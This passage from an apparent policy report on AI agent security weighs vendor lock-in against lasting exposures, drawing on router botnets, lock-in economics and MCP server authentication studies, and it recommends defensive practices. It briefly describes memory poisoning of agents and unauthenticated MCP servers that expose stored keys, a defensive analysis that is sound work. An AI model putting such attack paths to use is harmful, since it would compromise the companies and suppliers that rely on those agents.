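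The clearest evidence of lasting exposure comes from smaller botnets made of old routers. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were hijacking routers that makers no longer updated, and singled out models from 2010 or earlier. That month, the Justice Department shut down two services that sold access to such routers. One of them advertised more than 7,000 connections. In January 2024, the department disrupted another botnet that Chinese state hackers used to hide their attacks on American infrastructure. Nearly all of its routers were Cisco and Netgear models that were no longer supported.

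These botnets had only hundreds or thousands of devices, but the hackers needed just a few unremarkable American addresses to hide behind. Owners are also slow to replace old devices. Suppose a maker sold ten million routers of one model and owners replaced a fifth of the remaining ones each year. About 1.1 million would still be in use after ten years, and about 350,000 after 15. Even 350,000 is more devices than Mirai controlled for most of 2016, and any new flaw in that model would affect them all.

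Old devices have remained a danger for more than a decade, even though they probably don't account for most of today's largest botnets. Arrests help only for a while. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Canadian police arrested the alleged operator of the Kimwolf botnet in May 2026, but an arrest leaves the infected television boxes vulnerable, so another criminal can infect them again.

### What carries over to AI agents

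Most agents are much easier to fix than cameras because they run on the vendor's computers, where the vendor can replace a weak model for every customer in a day. The closest precedent is Deutsche Telekom's routers, which recovered within weeks. An agent that customers install and run themselves is more like a camera because it may stay on an old version until someone updates it. Such software would probably count as a "product with digital elements" under the Cyber Resilience Act, a category that McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes as a broad one covering hardware and software. Agents that customers use only through a website would mostly fall outside that category.

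Central updates also give attackers a valuable target. The flaw in Deutsche Telekom's routers was in the system the company used to manage them. In 2025, the Chinese security company XLab reported that Aisuru's operators had broken into a router maker's update server and used it to infect devices, expanding their botnet to more than 100,000. A signer should therefore ask how a vendor protects its updates as well as how quickly it can send them.

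A vendor also can't update systems it doesn't control. When a company connects the payment agent to its supplier mailbox, the mailbox system issues a key. Switching to a safer model doesn't cancel that key, and neither does ending the vendor contract. The stored credentials and connections may outlast the weakness that made them dangerous, and only the company can remove them.

Companies buying agents often have a stronger incentive to choose a secure product than camera buyers did. A company whose agent pays a false invoice loses its own money, and it can consult public red-team results, which camera buyers in 2015 didn't have. That incentive is much weaker when outsiders bear the loss, as they did with cameras. Agents also depend on a few suppliers, as the recorders did, so two vendors may be selling the same model with the same flaws.

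Rules for agents could also exempt the ones already running, as most of the device rules did. The payment company could then avoid the cost of a rebuild by keeping its old agent, and the exposure would legally continue. The signer can prevent this by requiring in the acceptance that the agent be shut down if it doesn't meet any relevant standard within, say, a year of the standard's publication.

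The company should also start its inventory when it connects its first agent. Federal agencies began counting their connected devices years after installing them, when the people who knew where the devices were had often left. Listing one agent, its keys and its owner takes a few minutes on the day someone connects it.

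## Whether early agent deployments cause lock-in or lasting exposures

With a good inventory, the payment company knows which keys, connections and settings it would have to change if a security standard for agents arrived. It may still find the change too expensive, which is lock-in, or it may make the change but leave an old weakness behind, which is a lasting exposure. Either can happen without the other, though people often call both "lock-in". Agencies that couldn't easily leave GCC High were locked in whether or not anyone ever broke into it. Many of Amazon's customers could have turned off the old credential service without noticing a difference, so they weren't locked in, yet their servers stayed exposed for years.

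A company that worries about lock-in should spend money on keeping its alternatives open, but if it worries more about lasting exposures, it would do better to spend the money on finding and disabling old keys and settings.

### The economics of lock-in

The standard account of lock-in comes from a 1989 paper on competing technologies by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Some technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each new user makes them more useful to the next. Suppose companies choose, one after another, between two ways of connecting agents to tools, A and B. Half would do $10,000 better with A, and the other half $10,000 better with B. Each existing user adds $100 to a design's value, because there are more ready-made tools for it and more engineers who know it. While the two designs have similar numbers of users, each company picks the one that suits it. But if A happens to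 get 101 users ahead, its lead is worth $10,100, so even companies that would naturally prefer B choose A, and A's lead keeps growing.

In general, the market locks in to one design once its lead exceeds d/r, where d is the strength, in dollars, of a company's natural preference and r is the value that each existing user adds. Arthur showed that if companies arrive in random order, one design's lead eventually passes this threshold, and chance decides which design that is. If the losing design would have improved faster with use, everyone ends up with the worse one.

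Paul David had made a similar argument in 1985 about the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout sped up enough to recover the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Even so, few offices switched.

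In a 1986 paper, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied the installed base, the people who already use the old technology when a better one arrives. Whoever switches first loses compatibility with everyone else and regains it only if others follow, so users may all wait even if they would all gain by moving together. The paper also describes the opposite danger, in which newcomers rush to the new technology and strand the people who still depend on the old one.

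In 1990, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story. They argued that the Navy experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably taken part in them. They also cited a 1956 government test in which typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than QWERTY typists who got extra practice. In later work they argued more generally that an early choice may persist because the alternatives are no better. People may also come to regret a choice when they couldn't have known better at the time, but keep it because changing would cost more than it gained. They count lock-in as an economic failure only if people knew of a better option and could have moved to it at a net gain, and they thought convincing examples were rare.

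Their objection applies to agents too. If a $250,000 rebuild would prevent only $100,000 of losses, the payment company is right to keep its old agent, and calling it "locked in" adds nothing. But the calculation has to include everyone's losses. If the rebuild would also prevent $200,000 of fraud against suppliers, it would save $300,000 in total, more than it costs, but the company would still have no financial reason to pay for it.

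### What ties a company to its agent

Custom integrations are the most obvious source of lock-in, and *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured part of the work of changing them. The study searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google were retiring. Programs that only sent a prompt to the model needed a median of six new lines of code, those with tools or agent functions needed 63, and those built on a fine-tuned model, which the developer had trained further on its own examples, needed 693. Agents therefore take about ten times as much new code to move as simple programs, but 63 lines is still a small job. These counts leave out retesting, which could easily take longer than writing the code. Fewer than one in 20 of the developers' notes on these changes mentioned a set of tests for the new model.

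An agent's memory can cause both lock-in and lasting exposure. After two years of dealing with a supplier, a payment agent may have useful notes that no other vendor's product can read. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) also describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts information that the agent stores and later acts on. A company that copies the old notes into a safer model may copy the attack as well.

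Broad credentials mainly cause lasting exposures. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers that let agents use a tool without a password, while the server itself uses a stored key to log in to the systems behind the tool. Anyone who finds such a server gets the key's access until someone revokes the key or closes the server.

Other ties have less to do with software. The staff who once processed invoices may have left, and a contract may commit the company to several years of spending. Agents in other departments or companies may depend on the agent's output. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents interact across organizations, some failures can't be addressed by any single organization's controls. The payment company could replace its own agent, but it couldn't make a supplier's agent stop trusting messages from the old one.

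A company can test for each of these ties.

| Tie | Sign of lock-in | Sign of a lasting exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Custom integrations | A trial move to another model takes months | Old connections still accept requests after the move |
| Stored memory and data | The new agent does much worse without notes it can't read | Planted or outdated notes still affect decisions |
| Broad credentials | Staff won't cancel a key because nobody knows what depends on it | A key from the old agent still works |
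| Staff who no longer do the work | A day of working by hand leaves a backlog that nobody can clear | Nobody left can recognize a false invoice |
| Contracts | Leaving early costs more than a better product would save | The vendor still has access after the contract ends |
| Other agents that rely on the output | Partners can't adapt to a replacement | Partners' agents still trust the old agent's account |

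Companies rarely publish such results, so the best public evidence comes from a technology that many agents share.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect agents to tools. Connecting five agent products to ten tools might otherwise take 50 separate connections, but with MCP it takes 15 pieces of software: one client for each product and one server for each tool. Each new server also makes every client more useful, which is the kind of increasing return that Arthur described. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's software kits quadrupled during the year to more than 400 million. If early agent deployments cause lock-in, it should be visible in MCP.

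The first version of MCP did not require remote servers to authenticate, or check, who was connecting. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the protocol's original purpose of connecting programs on one computer, where the user already trusts the software. But developers soon put MCP servers on the internet. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains that an exposed server without authentication accepts commands from anyone, and a stranger can start by requesting a list of its tools.

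The maintainers tightened the rules several times. In March 2025, they added an authorization framework that uses OAuth. The June revision required clients to specify which server an access token is for, to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 revision also barred clients from reusing credentials with any authorization service other than the one that issued them (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

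However, these rules apply only to servers that use authorization. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, confirms that authorization is still optional under the July 2026 revision. An operator can therefore adopt the newest version of MCP and still leave a server open to everyone.

### Counting exposed servers

Several researchers have counted servers without authentication. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) describes an early search by the security company Knostic, which found 1,862 servers on the internet and checked a sample by hand. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected machines and contacted each candidate to confirm that it was a working server. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined 11 sources, including code libraries and server directories. The engineer Aleinikov published the most recent count, which covers remote servers, in *MCP Server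 Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* on December 2, 2026.

| Count | Servers checked | Share without authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, 2025 | 119 | 100% |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 | 41% |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 464 | 23% |
| Aleinikov, December 2026 | 8,774 | 53% |

The apparent fall and later rise in the share isn't a trend, because each researcher looked at different servers in a different way. Headlines make the comparison even harder. Padilla's best-known figure, that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, is much higher than the 23% in the table because many servers without OAuth use a fixed key or token instead.

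The number of exposed servers has probably grown several times over since Goldberg's count. In May 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys found 12,520 MCP servers that required no credentials (Backlist, *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers*, 2026). Padilla cites a Censys figure of more than 21,000 endpoints for the same month, so even Censys's total depends on what it counts.

Many exposed servers are harmless. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of those without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations. However, one server meant for internal use gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, so adding OAuth doesn't by itself make a server secure.

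Long-lived keys are common as well. In Zhou and colleagues' count, 29% of servers relied on fixed tokens or keys, which typically work until someone cancels them. The security company Astrix had found in 2025 that 53% of about 5,200 open-source MCP servers relied on such keys. Astrix studied published code and Zhou's team studied running servers, so the lower figure doesn't prove that operators have improved. Padilla also found servers whose tokens were predictable or empty, which offer little protection even when new.

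### Were the old servers upgraded or outnumbered?

A falling share of old or open servers could mean that operators fixed them, or only that newer servers outnumbered them. To tell which, researchers have to follow the same servers over time. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 randomly chosen entries from the official MCP registry. The July 2026 revision had changed how a client opens a conversation with a server, so the researchers sent each server one opening message in the old style and one in the new style on October 24, and again on November 24.

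In October, 499 servers responded only to the old style. A month later, 395 of them still did. Another 27 had added the new style, six had started requiring credentials, 62 had stopped responding and nine gave other responses. Most of the 62 were on a single host whose connections failed, possibly because of a temporary fault. None of the 499 responded only to the new style.

Even the count of 27 upgrades may be too high. Sixteen were under one internet domain, which suggests that a single operator made most of the changes. Seventeen had refused the new-style message in October without credentials, so they may already have supported it. After excluding all servers with that problem, Wang and colleagues found 10 upgrades among 386 servers, or 2.6%, compared with 6.4% before the exclusion. One month of data is a weak basis for a projection, but if the lower rate continued, half of the old servers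 would still not have upgraded after two years. At the higher rate, half would upgrade in about ten and a half months.

While most old servers hadn't upgraded, new ones were arriving quickly. Of the 991 entries with retrievable histories, 581 had first appeared in the registry after late August. That leaves at most 419 older entries in the panel, so at least 80 of the 499 servers using the old version must have joined the registry a month or more after the new version came out.

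A server's protocol version is an imperfect guide to its security, because servers of either version may or may not require a password. Whether a server responds without credentials is a more direct clue. In Wang and colleagues' data, eight servers that did so in October required credentials in November, while six changed in the opposite direction. That is a net improvement of only two servers, although a server that responds to an opening message without credentials may still protect its tools.

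Old servers do seem to be riskier. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers in the registry. Among the 308 that offered a connection method that MCP's maintainers had deprecated in 2025, 44.2% had at least one high-severity warning, compared with 12.3% of those that used its replacement. But those old-style servers made up only 136 of the 1,599 with such warnings. As with cameras, most of the problem comes from newer products. Kraishan thinks the main cause is insecure defaults in the templates that developers copy. (The scanner makes many mistakes. When Kraishan checked 294 warnings by hand, only 56% were correct.)

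Some exposures end because the server disappears. Padilla found that 193 of 464 servers were missing three days later, but only nine of the 41 with the most serious risk rating were gone, so the most dangerous servers seem to last longer. If a missing server's web domain expires, an attacker could buy it and respond to any agent that still connects to it. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found expired domains among 15,465 listed servers, and no sign that the marketplaces vetted their listings.

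Operators can fix a flaw in old servers if they know about it and have the staff. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the organizations in its title and a software company all repaired the kind of weakness that a hacker used against Capital One. But a partial repair can leave the main weakness in place. By default, Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, gave an administrator's session to anyone who asked for one. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that earlier fixes shortened the life of the session's tokens but still let strangers obtain one. IBM disclosed the remaining flaw in October 2026.

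### Compatibility reduces lock-in but prolongs exposure

Wang and colleagues advise developers to keep supporting the old style if they want their clients to reach most servers. In November, a client without it would have been unable to reach 73% of the servers whose version the researchers could see. These servers are an installed base of the kind Farrell and Saloner described. But a server can support two versions of a protocol more easily than a typist can use two keyboards, so nobody has to give up compatibility to adopt the new version first.

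This makes lock-in to an old version of MCP unlikely, but it also removes much of the pressure to finish migrating. The specification sets no date for retiring the old versions as a whole. For individual features, Model Context Protocol (2026) guarantees at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. That is fair to operators who need time, but a deprecated feature with weaknesses can stay in use for at least as long. Amazon accepted the same tradeoff with its old credential service.

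Companies could still be locked in to MCP as a whole, since it would be hard to persuade thousands of tool makers to adopt a rival. But the maintainers have replaced large parts of the original design in less than two years, so companies that depend on MCP haven't been stuck with its 2024 version. Liebowitz and Margolis would want evidence that a clearly better protocol exists and can't attract users before calling such lock-in a failure, and no one has shown that. A shared protocol can also make companies less dependent on any one vendor. The payment company, for example, could connect a different agent to the same MCP servers. NIST supports such interoperability partly because it fears that developers will otherwise face "a fragmented ecosystem".

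### How often organizations change models and vendors

Companies change models often, partly because vendors force them to. When a vendor retires a model from its service, every request to it fails, so a weakness in that model can't last for a decade, as one in a camera can. But if a company has downloaded a model's weights, it can run that model for as long as it likes.

Kim estimates that 82% of the changes away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Neglect explains this better than lock-in does, because most of the changes were small enough to make in an afternoon. Not all of the projects broke. Two coders classed 40% of the genuine late changes they read as repairs to working software, and many of the rest were planned changes with no mention of breakage in their descriptions.

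Few projects changed vendors. Among those that named their new model, about 8% went to a different provider, while 16% added a second provider. Business surveys show a similar pattern. In mid-2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, reported that 11% of the teams it surveyed had switched vendors in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor. Andreessen Horowitz, another investment firm, surveyed technology chiefs at 100 large companies that year and found that 37% were using five or more models. A company that already uses several vendors should find it easier to leave one of them.

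Low switching rates could reflect either lock-in or satisfied customers, so it would help to look at customers with a good reason to leave. Kim found that projects whose software had broken were no more likely to change providers than others, which suggests some reluctance to switch. But staying was also very easy, because the old provider usually offered a replacement that required only changing a name in the code. Kim's data also leave out private code and projects that never moved. None of these figures measures how hard it is to leave a full agent platform, where the vendor may hold the memory, permissions and connections as well as the model.

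Falling prices give companies a reason to consider switching, because a newer model can often do the same work for a fraction of the cost, but the savings rarely cover a major rebuild. If the payment company spends $50,000 a year on its model and a rival offers the same performance for a tenth of the price, switching saves $45,000 a year, so a $250,000 rebuild would take more than five years to pay for itself. AI may lower the cost of the rebuild. Of the changes that Kim matched to a retirement, 43% listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author.

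The case against lock-in is therefore strong for models, moderate for vendors and largely untested for whole agent platforms. It does little to rule out lasting exposures, because a company that changes models every six months can still leave old access keys active.

### Keeping a later change affordable

Preparation is worth paying for if it makes a likely rebuild much cheaper. The payment company had a 60% chance of a $250,000 rebuild. If spending $40,000 now would reduce that cost to $100,000, it would save $90,000 on average, for a net gain of $50,000.

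Short-lived credentials do the most to prevent lasting exposures. Suppose the company's 30 agents have four keys each, and staff overlook 5% of the keys when they replace the agents, leaving six old keys. An attacker could use a permanent key years later, but keys that expire after an hour would be useless by the end of the day. The company needs a reliable service to issue new keys, because the agents will stop working if that service fails. The service also has to stop renewing keys for retired agents, or those agents will continue to have valid keys.

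A central permission layer is a gateway that checks every agent's requests against the company's rules. The rules stay in place when the company changes models, and engineers can adapt one gateway to a new standard instead of adapting 30 agents. The company can also use the gateway to block old versions of MCP and servers that lack authentication, without waiting for others to upgrade.

The gateway should also raise an alarm when a server's address changes. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but MCP doesn't notify installed clients of them, so a client can't distinguish a move from a takeover. However, a gateway is also an attractive target and another product that the company may struggle to leave. It also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on time. In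 Kim's study, only about 3% of the changes were in code that already had a layer for swapping models, and 70% of those still came after the shutdown date.

The company should keep its own copies of the agent's instructions, approvals, logs and test cases, in formats that other products can read. The test cases are probably the most valuable, because the company can use them to check quickly whether a new model handles difficult invoices and known attacks. It should be more selective with the agent's memory, transferring only facts that staff can check, such as a supplier's payment terms.

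Once a year, engineers could extend the monthly shutdown practice to test how hard it would be to leave the vendor. They could run a day's invoices through another vendor's model in a test environment and record how many hours the move took, then retire the test agent and try all of its old keys. The hours directly measure lock-in, and any key that still works is a lasting exposure. Both results belong in the evidence for the next renewal of the risk acceptance.

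Contracts can give buyers time and a way to leave. Kim estimates that 89% of moves away from Anthropic's retired models came after shutdown, following notices of 60 to 114 days. Kim's estimate is 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents that closed after a year's notice. Some of the difference may be because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which forces developers to plan. Still, buyers have good reason to ask for a year's notice, or at least more than the 60-day minimum Anthropic promises.

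A vendor is unlikely to guarantee that its product will meet a standard that doesn't exist yet. But it may agree to a contract term that lets the customer leave without a fee if the product doesn't meet a recognized standard for agent security within twelve months of the standard's publication. The EU's Data Act already gives customers of many cloud services a right to switch providers and take their data, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. The contract should also set a date for the vendor to turn off the old interface for that customer once the new one works, or both may stay on for years.
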